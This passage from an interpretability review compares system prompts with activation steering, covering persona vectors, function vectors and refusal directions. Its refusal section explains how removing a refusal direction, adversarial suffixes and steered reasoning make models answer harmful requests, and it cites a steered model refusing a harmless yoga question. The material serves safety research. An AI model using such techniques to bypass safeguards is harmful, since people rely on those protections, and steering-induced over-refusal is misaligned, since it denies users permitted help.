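Cheng and Kriegeskorte looked only at the token position just before the answer. A system prompt that sets a tone has to work throughout the answer, and its effect varies from token to token, unlike that of an ordinary steering vector. Heyman and Vandeputte measured the length of Δ_i at every token of answers written under an instruction to be sycophantic. This length was consistently larger at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could turn towards flattery or away from it.

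Attention offers a plausible explanation. A token takes in the instruction only to the extent that its query matches the instruction's keys, and the query is computed from the token's own activation. Heyman and Vandeputte therefore reasoned that the activation without the instruction should already indicate how strongly the instruction would act there. They built this into what they call a prompt steering replacement (PSR) model:

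h′ = h + α λ(h) z, with λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b)

As in ordinary steering, *z* is a fixed direction and α sets the overall strength, but here the coefficient λ(h) also varies by token. If w·h + b is 2 at the start of a sentence, the method adds 2αz there, and if it is −0.5 in the middle of a word, the method adds nothing.

This formula is closely related to the affine map. Wherever λ(h) is above zero, the new state is

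h′ = (I + αzwᵀ)h + αbz

where *I* is the identity matrix. This is an affine map that can mix coordinates in only one way, since whatever it reads along *w* it writes along *z*. Cheng and Kriegeskorte's affine map has no such restriction, so we should expect a PSR model to fail on instructions whose effect needs more than one direction.

To train a PSR model, Heyman and Vandeputte collected answers that the language model had written under an instruction and kept the successful ones. They then adjusted *z*, *w* and *b* so that the steered activations matched the prompted ones as closely as possible. In another version, they adjusted these parameters only to make the prompted answers more probable, without matching the activations. They applied the formula either in one layer or in every layer, with separate parameters for each layer.

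The experiments covered three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Stronger steering usually makes text less coherent, so every method was compared at the coherence that prompting achieved. The table shows how strongly the answers expressed the trait, on a scale from 0 to 100. All the steering methods except the difference in means were trained to match the prompted activations.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
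|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

The token-dependent coefficient helped a great deal with vectors in a single layer but made little difference with vectors in every layer, where constant vectors alone beat the prompt in two of the three models. So although prompts do produce the uneven pattern, a steering method can be as effective as a prompt without imposing it.

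Part of the reason is that the model can restore the pattern itself. Heyman and Vandeputte compared each method's effect on the activations with the prompt's:

relative error = ‖Δ_prompt − Δ_method‖ / ‖Δ_prompt‖

An error of 1 is no better than leaving the model unsteered. Adding a vector in one layer raised the error above 1 in that layer, so the activations were less like the prompted ones than they would have been without steering. In later layers the error fell below 1, and even the effect of adding the same vector at every token began to peak at the same tokens as the prompt's effect. The all-layer PSR model did much better for sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B. From layer 10 onwards, its activations were closer to the prompted ones than those produced by another prompt asking for the same trait.

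A method can closely imitate a prompt's activations without revealing how the prompt works. The all-layer PSR model and the all-layer constant vectors both came close to the prompted activations, but their directions in the same layer had little in common. Training adjusts all the layers together, so a vector in one layer can compensate for errors in another. To understand what the prompt does in each layer, Heyman and Vandeputte recommend replacing one layer at a time in an otherwise prompted run.

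Another test covered 500 concepts on each of two Gemma models, using a score from 0 to 2 that combines the presence of the concept, fluency and relevance. The all-layer PSR models scored 0.87 and 1.12, compared with 0.73 and 1.08 for prompting. But on the smaller model, the PSR answers were noticeably less relevant to the question than the prompted ones.

### Where one direction is not enough

Formatting instructions were harder to replace. Heyman and Vandeputte used 12 types, such as writing in lower case or dividing the answer into sections. With the instruction in the prompt, four models complied in 62 to 86 per cent of answers. All-layer PSR models trained to match the prompted activations complied in 49 to 71 per cent, less often than with prompting in all four models. For several types of instruction, training hardly reduced the mismatch.

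Some of this was unavoidable, because five of the 12 types take an argument, such as the number of sections, and a PSR model trained for "sections" cannot receive the number. But when Heyman and Vandeputte left those types out, models trained to match the activations still did worse than prompting in all four cases. PSR models trained only on the answers now beat prompting in three of the four. These models probably produced the format in a different way from the prompt, since one direction per layer could not reproduce the prompted activations.

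A trait such as sycophancy might be simpler because it shifts many word choices in roughly the same way, while instructions to start with a title or avoid commas require different actions at different points. A full system prompt usually combines many such instructions. Heyman and Vandeputte present their method as a replacement for single instructions, and their results provide no evidence that it could yet replace a whole system prompt.

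### Reading a trait from a system prompt

System prompts often describe a character for the model to adopt. Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are activation directions for character traits. To find one, an experimenter writes one system prompt that calls for the trait and another that calls for its opposite, has the model answer the same questions under both, and takes the difference between the mean activations over the answer tokens. The method also works for ways of reasoning. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) describes a vector made from the prompts "Respond like a strategic planner" and "Do not plan or outline."

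If a system prompt moves the activations along such a direction, the trait should be readable from them before the model writes anything. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, built a tool on this idea for people who design their own chatbots. They made vectors for eight traits in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. For each trait, another model wrote five pairs of opposed system prompts and 40 questions, which gave 400 answers. They kept only the answers in which a judge model detected the requested trait or its opposite.

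To score a new system prompt, they take the activation *a* at its last token and project it onto the persona vector *v*:

s = a·v / ‖v‖

They tested the scores on prompts written by a model, with five prompts to express each trait at each level from 1 to 5. The requested level explained 73 to 90 per cent of the variance in the score for empathy, sociability, formality, humour and toxicity, 56 to 57 per cent for sycophancy and encouragement, and 34 per cent for hallucination.

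These numbers show that the direction tracks the level of a trait requested in the system prompt. Karny and colleagues did not compare the scores with the chatbot's answers, so the results don't establish whether the direction predicts its behaviour. This matters most for a trait like hallucination, which designers rarely request but would like to be warned about. The numbers are also somewhat optimistic, because Karny and colleagues chose the layer with the best average fit on the same prompts.

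The score also depends on how the prompt is written. Shorter prompts with the same meaning received more extreme scores, and scores were stable only when the prompt consisted of complete, properly punctuated sentences. Traits can also overlap. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.60 between the vectors for nervousness and carelessness, so a high score for one will tend to come with a high score for the other.

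In a study with 80 people, Karny and colleagues found that designers misjudged 11 of 15 traits of their own chatbots. The researchers treated the persona scores as the correct values, but where a designer and a score disagreed, the designer may sometimes have been right about how the chatbot would behave.

### Adding the persona vector back

Adding a direction that detects a trait doesn't necessarily produce the trait. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested this for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*. They added each persona vector at five strengths and had a judge model score the answers from 0 to 100. They called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and rose by no more than 10 points with steering. A trait was steerable if it started below 70 and rose by at least 10, and intractable if it started low and stayed there or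 if they could not make a usable vector.

In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits were steerable, 24 natural and one intractable. In gpt-oss-20b, 18 were steerable, 29 natural and five intractable. The gpt-oss-20b total is one lower because no vector could be made for "evil", as the model refused to write examples when its system prompt contained the word. The largest gains were for exaggeration, hallucination and sycophancy. All nine task-related traits, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented, were natural in both models.

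So adding the vector produces many traits that the models don't normally show. But a rise of 10 points is a low threshold, and the average gains were modest: 21 points for general personality traits in Qwen3-8B, and 11 in gpt-oss-20b. These averages understate what the best vector can do, because they include natural traits, which had little room to rise, and layers where steering worked less well. The judge was gpt-oss-20b, so it also scored its own answers. On three traits, though, Zeng and colleagues found that its scores followed the same pattern as those of a judge that other researchers had checked against human ratings.

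Heyman and Vandeputte's table compares the persona vector directly with the prompt. The difference-in-means row gives the results for the persona vector, which they made with Chen and colleagues' code. When its answers were as coherent as the prompted ones, the vector produced trait scores of 29 to 35, compared with 72 to 96 for the prompts. When they let coherence fall to 80 out of 100, the vector's scores rose to between 46 and 75. A persona vector therefore captures something that the system prompt uses, but adding it in one layer reproduces only part of the prompt's effect.

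The recipe also depends on a prompt that gets the model to show the trait. gpt-oss-20b refused to act out "evil", so there were no evil responses whose activations could be averaged. Base models haven't learned to follow system prompts, so *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) had to adapt the prompts to get persona vectors from them. A failed extraction in either case doesn't mean that the model has no representation of the trait.

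### Instructions and worked examples

A prompt can also show the model what to do through examples. The examples in "Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago, Egypt:" call for the same answer as the instruction in "Map a country to its capital city. Egypt:". If the model first turned both prompts into the same representation of the task, their wording would matter only until that representation had formed.

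Davidson and colleagues tested this idea with function vectors on about 50 simple tasks. To make a function vector, they add up the average outputs of the 20 attention heads that did most to restore the right answer in their patching test:

v = Σ (average output of head *j* on the task), over the 20 best heads

Adding *v* to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model can make the model perform the task even when the prompt doesn't specify it. Davidson and colleagues showed that this works with vectors derived from instructions as well as from examples. In the best models, instruction vectors raised accuracy from below 20 per cent to above 50 per cent.

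Most of the best heads differ between instructions and examples, so Davidson and colleagues also combined the heads chosen for one kind of prompt with the outputs recorded under the other. Accuracy fell in every case, but usually less when they used the instruction heads with outputs recorded under examples. The instruction heads seem to play at least a minor part in learning from examples, more than the example heads do in following instructions. Instructions also depended less on any single head, so their effect is probably spread across more heads.

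By this measure, training in following instructions did not bring the two closer together, since they shared the same number of heads before and after it. In the OLMo-2 family, whose developers released a model from each training stage, instruction vectors became more effective after fine-tuning on example answers and again after training on preferences. The final stage of reinforcement learning had little effect. Vectors taken from the fully trained models also worked in several of the corresponding base models, so those base models could already use the signal, even though they produced a weaker version of it when given instructions.

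Adding the instruction vector and the example vector together usually worked better than adding either one alone. The two may contain different information, but in some models adding the same vector twice did about as well, so some of the benefit comes from steering more strongly.

*Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* (Luo, Darrell and Bar, 2024) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It studies models that read both text and images, and uses task vectors instead of function vectors. A task vector is the complete state at one token, usually the colon just before the answer. The experimenter copies it into the same position in a new question that does not mention the task.

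Task vectors from text examples also worked on images. In the model Idefics2, copying one vector gave 51 per cent correct answers across six tasks, while putting the same text examples in the prompt gave 18 per cent. The examples had evidently produced a usable representation of the task, but without the copying the model often failed to apply it to an image. A vector from a written instruction did about as well as one from five text examples, and the average of the two vectors did 18 per cent better than the example vector alone.

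Luo and colleagues also translated the states into the words they made most probable. In roughly the first half of the layers, the state at the colon mostly reflected the colon itself. Over about the next 40 per cent, it reflected a summary of the task, such as "headquarters" for capitals or "currency" for money. It reflected the answer only in the last layers. In the middle stage, the vectors from text and image examples grouped by task rather than by format.

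These results can be reconciled because Davidson and colleagues compared the attention heads that carry information about the task, whereas Luo and colleagues compared the resulting state. Different heads can write similar information into the same position. Davidson and colleagues found some sign of this in the heads that both kinds of prompt used, where the outputs under instructions and examples were more alike in later layers.

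The evidence for a single shared state is stronger for text and image examples than for instructions. An instruction vector that works can specify the task, but it may not match the vector from examples. Averaging the two improves results, perhaps because it reduces noise in two estimates of the same vector, or perhaps because, as Luo and colleagues suggest, the instruction defines the task while the examples clarify the format of the answer. Davidson and colleagues also note that their method could have missed a common representation.

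Function vectors and task vectors are fixed before the new question arrives, so they have the same limitation as a constant steering vector. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (2026) replaces them with operators that scale the output of each attention head and add to it, so the effect depends on the current state. The affine map and the PSR model make the same kind of correction for instructions.

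A monitor meant to detect which task a model is performing could miss a task given as an instruction if it measures the attention heads used when the same task is given through examples. Reading the model's state shortly before the answer looks more promising, although the best evidence for this comes from six simple tasks in models that handle images.

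## Refusal as a test case

So far, the evidence for each signal comes mostly from a different behaviour: output language for triggers, character traits for persona vectors, and short tasks for function vectors. Refusal lets us compare the signals on one behaviour. An operator can ask for it in a system prompt, a developer can train a refusal token, and an experimenter can increase or decrease it by shifting the activations along a direction. Safety training also makes chat models refuse harmful requests without any added signal, which gives us a baseline for comparing the three methods.

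Refusals are not always easy to recognise. Many researchers identify them by searching answers for phrases such as "I'm sorry". *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) checked this method on 50 answers from a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Phrase matching recognised 36 per cent of the refusals, while a safety classifier recognised 84 per cent. Refusal rates from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable.

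### One direction in 13 models

The refusal direction comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took 128 harmful instructions, such as a request to develop a computer virus, and 128 harmless ones, such as a request for two benefits of going to college. They computed the difference in mean activations between the two sets at the formatting tokens that follow the user's message, just before the model answers. This gave one candidate direction for each layer and token position, and they kept the one that worked best on separate examples.

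To test the direction, they first removed it from the activations at every layer and token while the models read 100 new harmful instructions. Models that normally refused nearly all of these instructions mostly complied. They then added the direction at one layer while the models read 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse. Asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide them because yoga can be dangerous. For security, this means refusal training gives little protection once someone can modify a model's weights or activations.

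The success of removal is evidence that the models normally rely on something along this direction when they refuse.

Text can also act on the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues appended an adversarial suffix, a string that an algorithm had optimised to make a model comply, to 128 harmful instructions for Qwen 1.8B Chat. At the last token, the activations' similarity to the refusal direction fell to about the level for harmless instructions. It stayed high with random suffixes of the same length. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction shifted their attention from the instruction to the suffix. They tested only one suffix on one small model, but the result shows that text can turn refusal off through the direction that the experimenters had found by subtraction.

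### Recognising harm and refusing

Harmful and harmless instructions differ both in content and in whether the model is about to refuse, so contrasting them does not isolate refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction could represent harm or danger instead.

One remedy is to use only harmful requests. *ALTSTEER* (2026) computes

v = mean(h for harmful requests the model refuses) − mean(h for harmful requests it answers)

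Both groups consist of harmful requests, so the subtraction removes much of the effect of harmful content. It probably doesn't remove all of it, because the requests a model answers are likely to be milder or better disguised than those it refuses.

According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked at different token positions and found a harmfulness direction at the user's instruction and a refusal direction at the formatting tokens after it. Their interventions indicated that the two are separate mechanisms. A jailbreak (an input that gets around a model's refusals) could suppress the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

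This distinction would explain an apparent conflict between two earlier results. Zou and colleagues found that adversarial suffixes hardly changed a model's representation of harmfulness, whereas Arditi and colleagues found that a suffix strongly weakened the refusal direction. Both results can be right if the suffix acts after the model has represented the request as harmful. A monitor that reads this representation might still detect a harmful request that the model has failed to refuse.

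### How many directions control refusal

Other researchers have questioned whether there is only one refusal direction. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), again as *Minionese* summarises them, found whole cones of directions that control refusal. A cone of this kind contains every combination

r = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_k v_k, with every aᵢ ≥ 0

where the vᵢ are a few basic directions. Any direction inside the cone can raise or lower refusal.

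This need not contradict the original result, because an experimenter may need only one direction even if many would do. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, measure how many are needed. They call a behaviour *t*-dimensional if control improves as they use up to *t* directions together and then levels off. To remove *k* directions at once, they compute

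h′ = (I − P)h

where *P* projects an activation onto the space that the *k* directions span. With one direction, this is ordinary ablation. A steered answer counts as a success only if it is also coherent.

Wang and colleagues tried one, two, three and five directions in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For safety refusals, one direction was enough to cause or suppress refusals, and adding more helped little. They extracted directions from the same examples by three methods: clustering, PCA and a related decomposition that does not subtract the average first. All three worked in Qwen, and all but PCA worked in Llama.

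They also studied what they call refusal in general contexts, comparing refusing and helpful answers to the same harmless questions. Even five directions did not give reliable control. In Llama, removing them did not suppress refusals in any of four test settings. In Qwen, removing them changed refusals but also made the text much less coherent.

Wang and colleagues conclude that general refusal has a richer geometry than safety refusal. However, they recorded activations at the end of the request for safety refusals, but at the end of the complete answer for general refusals. Ye and colleagues found that activations recorded after a behaviour produce much worse steering vectors than activations recorded just before it. Some of the apparent complexity of general refusal may therefore come from this difference in recording position.

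Safety refusals also vary. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 categories of prompts that models refuse or fail to answer. These included hate speech, requests for professional advice, incomplete questions, tasks beyond the model's abilities, and harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. In Gemma 2 9B, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were nearly at right angles.

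Adding almost any of the directions nevertheless had a similar effect. Joad and colleagues used a test set on which the unsteered models refused half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones. In three models, ten of the 11 directions raised both refusal rates to at least 85 per cent. The exception was the direction for incomplete questions, which left both rates at about half in Qwen-7B-Chat. The wording of the refusals differed between directions. The direction from questions that treat the model as a person produced answers stressing that the model is not human, while the direction for incomplete questions produced brief expressions of confusion.

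When a model refuses nearly everything, it's hard to see differences between the directions that caused the refusals. Joad and colleagues report the same trade-off at weaker settings, but removing the directions showed the differences more clearly. On harmful prompts from all the categories, removing a single category's direction usually eliminated less than a quarter of the refusals, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of categories eliminated 70 to 87 per cent.

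They attribute this to a core of shared features. Using sparse autoencoders, they found a small set of features that recur across the categories and a larger number specific to particular subjects or styles of refusal. There may also be a simpler reason. Each category's direction came from only 32 examples on each side, so it probably contained some of the category's subject matter, which mixing the categories would average out. Arditi and colleagues drew their harmful instructions from several collections, so their direction is probably closer to the mixed one. That would explain why removing it worked so well.

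### Missing knowledge and safety

A model can also decline because it doesn't know the answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of refusal on 213 sets of four closely matched questions. One question in each set asks about something fictional or unsupported, such as the phone number of a person who doesn't exist. Another has a similar form but a real and sensitive target. The other two are versions of these questions that the model should answer. Subtracting the model's activations on each answerable version from those on its counterpart gives a direction for knowledge refusals and one for safety refusals.

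In three models, each with and without extra refusal training, the cosine similarity between the two directions peaked at 0.70 to 0.79. Son and colleagues also computed a common direction halfway between them, and found that each had a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along it. This second figure adds no evidence, because it follows from the first. If two directions of length one have a cosine similarity *c*, the component of each along the line halfway between them is

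√((1 + c)/2)

For c = 0.75, this is 0.94. Even with a similarity of only 0.19, it would be 0.77.

Probes trained to distinguish safety refusals from their answerable versions also classified 81 to 86 per cent of the knowledge questions correctly. Probes trained on the knowledge questions classified only 58 to 63 per cent of the safety questions correctly, where guessing would give 50. Son and colleagues suggest that safety refusals rely more on the shared component. The knowledge probes may also have learned to recognise unfamiliar names, which would help little with questions about real people.

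They describe the model as first committing to refuse and then specifying why. The part of the knowledge direction that safety refusals don't share became prominent only in the last few layers. When they translated the last layer's directions into words, the common direction favoured "sorry" and "regret", while the difference between the two directions separated words about availability from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". In one example, adding the part specific to each kind of refusal also shifted the reason the model gave. The timing is less certain than the content because activations usually grow in length from layer to layer and the measurement doesn't correct for this, so the late rise may look sharper than it is.

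Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, found much less overlap. They computed directions for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and safety, each from 64 pairs of questions that differed only in the phrase that should make the model abstain. In Qwen3-4B, the similarity was 0.19 between the knowledge and safety directions, 0.16 between ambiguity and knowledge, and 0.09 between ambiguity and safety.

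Son and colleagues measured the similarity between the directions at the layer where it was highest, while Itai and colleagues compared the directions at the layers where each steered best. Son and colleagues also matched the subject and form of their knowledge and safety questions. Asking for a fictional person's phone number still resembles asking for private information, so some of their knowledge refusals may have had a safety element. Itai and colleagues asked knowledge questions such as who wrote a novel, which have little in common with harmful requests.

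A similarity of 0.19 is small but not negligible, because two random directions in Qwen3-4B's 2,560-dimensional activation space would usually have a similarity within 0.04 of zero. Steering one kind of refusal could also affect another. When asked about a film character who doesn't exist, the model without steering said that it didn't recall the character. After Itai and colleagues subtracted the safety direction, it named an invented actress. But subtracting the ambiguity direction hardly affected safety refusals.

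### The components that carry a refusal vector

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering*, traced how adding a refusal vector affects a model's answer. They ran Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B on the same text with and without the vector, and estimated how much each connection between components contributed to its effect. They measured the effect by the model's preference for the next token it would choose with steering over the one it would choose without it. To test a set of connections, they let the vector act only through that set and measured how much of the full effect remained, much as Kulumba and colleagues did for the French trigger. About 10 per cent of the connections were enough to recover 85 per cent of the effect.

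In Gemma and Llama, three refusal vectors, one computed as a difference in means and two trained by gradient descent, had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but their effects passed through largely the same connections. In most comparisons, at least 90 per cent of the connections in the smaller set were also in the larger one, and the set found for one vector worked for the others. Some overlap is expected because all three vectors were applied at the same layer, but the result is not trivial, since random sets twice as large recovered less than 10 per cent of the effect. The overlap helps explain how several different directions can control refusal equally well.

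The experimenters then blocked parts of the vector's influence while the model generated its answers. The table shows how much this reduced the steering effect on average.

| What the vector could not change | Loss of effect |
|---|---|
| How much attention each position receives | 9% |
| The attention values, directly or indirectly | 64% |
| The attention values, directly | 47% |
| The input to the MLPs, directly | 45% |

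A short calculation shows why the attention weights matter so little. Let a_ij be the weight that an attention head at position *i* gives to position *j*, and let *W* be the matrix that turns an activation into what the head copies. Leaving aside the rescaling of activations before each layer, a head that reads activations with the vector *s* added at every position writes

Σ_j a_ij W(h_j + αs) = Σ_j a_ij W h_j + αWs

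Because the same vector is present at every position and the attention weights sum to one, the last term reduces to αWs, which the head adds wherever it attends.

Unlike a steering vector, an instruction in the prompt affects the model's output only if attention heads attend to its tokens. The adversarial suffix that Arditi and colleagues studied worked at least partly by changing where heads attended. Text and a steering vector can therefore affect the same refusal direction through different parts of the attention mechanism. Cheng and colleagues did not trace the effect of a prompt, so a direct comparison of the two would still be useful.

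They also translated the contributions of individual attention heads into words. One head in Gemma consistently promoted words such as "forbidding", and others promoted words connected with harm. The vector apparently still mixes harm and refusal, as we would expect from the contrast used to produce it.

### When the model reasons before answering

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before answering, and that text becomes part of the context for the answer. Yang and colleagues tested how this affects steering in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using 100 harmful requests that the model normally refused. They steered the model against the refusal direction and varied what happened to the reasoning.

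| Reasoning in the context | Steering during the answer | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | no | 0% |
| Original | yes | 39% |
| None | yes | 70% |
| Rewritten under steering | yes | 94% |
| Rewritten under steering | no | 48% |

Steering reversed fewer than half of the refusals when the original reasoning was kept. That reasoning came from runs where the model refused, so it probably contained reasons to refuse that counteracted the steering vector. Steering was most effective when it could also change the reasoning.

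The last row is the most useful for comparing signals. The model answered 48 per cent of the requests with no change to its activations, only because its context contained reasoning from a steered run. The vector had shaped the text of that reasoning, which then worked like a prompt. Steering during the answer raised the figure to 94 per cent, so the text did not carry the whole effect.

The 70 per cent figure without reasoning is harder to interpret because the comparison has no run with both reasoning and steering turned off, and the model may refuse less often when it can't reason first. Yang and colleagues also studied only one model and did not test which sentences in the reasoning mattered.

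Itai and colleagues give an example of steering that changes the reasoning itself. They asked Qwen3-4B when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance. Without steering, it confidently gave the year 1940. With the ambiguity direction added, it generated reasoning that "the bill" could mean several pieces of legislation, and a question about which one was meant. Steering had nearly the same pattern of effects across layers whether the model's reasoning was on or off. This fits Yang and colleagues' result, because here too the model wrote its reasoning while being steered.

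### Prompted refusals and refusal tokens

Few studies directly test whether prompting a model to refuse moves its activations along the same direction as trained refusal. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024) comes close. It examines safety prompts, which instruct a model to avoid harmful answers. These prompts moved the representations of queries in general towards refusal, but did not clearly improve the models' ability to recognise harmful queries. However, the paper defines its refusal direction by the model's probability of refusing, so it may not be the same direction that Arditi and colleagues found.

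Wang and colleagues computed directions from ordinary harmful and harmless requests, then removed them while the model was prompted to refuse. Removing one direction still suppressed refusals when the instruction was to refuse harmful requests, but removal had little effect when the instruction was to refuse every request.

The two instructions may work differently. To follow the first, a model has to judge whether a request is harmful, so that instruction may depend on the mechanism from safety training. The second requires no such judgement, and the model may follow it as it would any other instruction about its answers. This difference is the clearest evidence that a requested refusal does not need the trained refusal direction. The second instruction may still move activations along that direction, because another pathway could be enough to produce the refusal after experimenters remove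 the direction.

In some older models, a system prompt can still cause refusals after the refusal direction is removed. Arditi and colleagues removed this direction from three Llama-2 models and tested them on 159 harmful requests. The models complied with 61 to 80 per cent of the requests without a system prompt, but only 4 to 23 per cent with Llama-2's default prompt, which includes an instruction to avoid harmful content. Three Qwen models complied with 75 to 84 per cent whether or not they had their own, much shorter default prompt. Giving the Llama-2 prompt to two of them made little difference.

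In Llama-2, even a prompt about harmful content can restore refusals after the refusal direction has been removed. The content of the prompt may not be the only reason. Across 12 different system prompts, the rate for Llama-2 7B averaged 30 per cent and varied widely, while the rate for Qwen 7B stayed close to 77 per cent. The experimenters also computed the direction from requests without a system prompt, and Llama-2 may represent refusal somewhat differently when one is present.

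There is indirect evidence from Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *COSMIC*, who computed refusal directions while a system prompt told the model to refuse everything. If such a prompt moves harmless requests to where harmful ones already are, the difference between the two groups should shrink and no longer give a useful direction. They then removed each direction from the model without the system prompt and counted how many harmful requests it answered:

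| Model | Direction from ordinary requests | Direction from requests under the refusal prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 83% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 89% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90% | 55% |

Even when the prompt made them refuse both harmful and harmless requests, the Llama models still distinguished between the two in a way that controlled refusal. The prompt therefore didn't put all requests into the same refusing state. In Qwen2.5-72B, this contrast mostly disappeared. Prompted and trained refusals could share a direction in that model, or the prompt could have changed the activations in some other way that made the estimate unreliable.

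There may be no published test of this kind for refusal tokens. The nearest result again comes from *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, which trains a safety prompt made of learned vectors. The training moves queries along or against the estimated refusal direction, and it improved the models' resistance to harmful requests and jailbreaks. So a learned input can act along such a direction when it is trained to, but Jain and colleagues did not train their refuse and respond tokens with that aim.

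The refusal direction could matter at two points. At the end of the user's message, it may help determine which of these tokens the model predicts. Once the refuse token is in the context, the model may use the direction again to write the refusal, or it may continue with the kind of text that followed the token in training. An experimenter could distinguish between these two explanations by inserting the refuse token after harmless questions and removing the direction only from that position onwards. If the model still refused, this would show that the token can cause refusal without the direction.

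The same experiment should measure how far the token and a written instruction each move the activations along the refusal direction. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), a study of models that read images, tests a refusal direction under different instructions and compares it with random directions and directions computed from shuffled labels. Similar controls would suit this experiment.

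## When a prompt and a vector are interchangeable

Prompted and trained refusals can look the same in the output but depend on different parts of the model. Similarly, a prompt and a steering vector can be interchangeable in some respects but not others. Researchers have found that examples in a prompt and a steering vector can substitute for each other at a predictable rate. Changing a single token's activation can exactly reproduce an added prompt token's effect on the output of an attention head. But there is also a proof that steering almost never puts a model in a state that any prompt would produce. The last three results are compatible because they concern the model's answers, the output of one attention head, and complete activations, respectively.

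### Trading examples for steering strength

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe both kinds of control in terms of Bayesian inference. Let *c* be a concept, such as a character the model could adopt, and c′ everything else. After the model has read a prompt *x*, Bayes' rule gives

log [p(c | x) / p(c′ | x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

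The left side is the log-odds of the concept. On the right, the prior measures how strongly the model favours *c* before reading the prompt, and the other term measures the evidence in the prompt. Bigelow and colleagues propose that worked examples add evidence, while steering shifts the prior in proportion to its strength *m*. Earlier work had found that each further example counts for less, so they let the evidence grow as a power of the number of examples *N*:

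log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here *b* is the prior log-odds without steering, *a* and γ set the size of the two effects, and α sets how quickly examples lose value. The model's probability of giving the answer that fits the concept is 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)).

As an invented example, suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions about its tastes, and the prompt contains N examples in which the assistant answers like a keen gardener. Suppose the log-odds that the model also answers like a keen gardener are −6 + √N without steering, and a steering vector adds 2 to them.

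| Examples | Log-odds, unsteered | Gardener's answer | Log-odds, steered | Gardener's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% | −4 | 1.8% |
| 4 | −4 | 1.8% | −2 | 12% |
| 16 | −2 | 12% | 0 | 50% |
| 36 | 0 | 50% | 2 | 88% |
| 64 | 2 | 88% | 4 | 98% |

Without steering, the log-odds reach zero at 36 examples, and from there on the model favours the gardener's answer. With steering, this happens at 16. In general, the crossing point is

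N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

The same vector raises the probability by less than two percentage points when the prompt has no examples, but by 38 points when it has 16, so a vector that seems almost useless on a short prompt can have a large effect on a long one. Adding the vector has the same effect as adding four examples to a prompt that has none, or 20 examples to a prompt that already has 16, because later examples add less.

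Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation on five sets of questions asking the model whether a statement was something it would say. Three sets concerned psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, and two concerned nihilistic views. Half the statements in each set called for "yes" and half for "no", so a model could not fit the character by always agreeing. They gave Llama-3.1-8B between 0 and 128 examples and added a contrastive vector at varying strengths in one layer, with 100 random sequences of examples for each setting. They fitted the equation's four parameters to the average probabilities at most steering strengths, then predicted the averages at the strengths they had left out.

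The predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98, and the predicted crossing points correlated with the observed ones at 0.97. The first correlation was similar for Qwen-2.5-7B (0.98), Gemma-2-9B (0.97) and Llama-3.1-70B (0.98), though the larger Llama needed only a few examples to adopt a character. It fell to 0.87 for traits that the model already favoured, such as openness, and was 0.96 in a task where the model had to learn swapped labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences.

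These correlations are a fairly lenient test. Most of the held-out strengths lie between strengths used for fitting, and the probability rises smoothly with both steering and examples, so other smooth formulas might do nearly as well. The crossing points are better evidence, because the equation can predict them only if it gets the trade-off between the two signals right. The equation predicts averages over many prompts, which Bigelow and colleagues note it fits better than individual results.

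The equation holds only for moderate steering. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was restricted to strengths between −3 and 3 for the three personality traits and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the nihilistic views. With much stronger steering, the probability returned to about 50 per cent, even after many examples, so a strong vector does not simply give the model an extreme prior. In another model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

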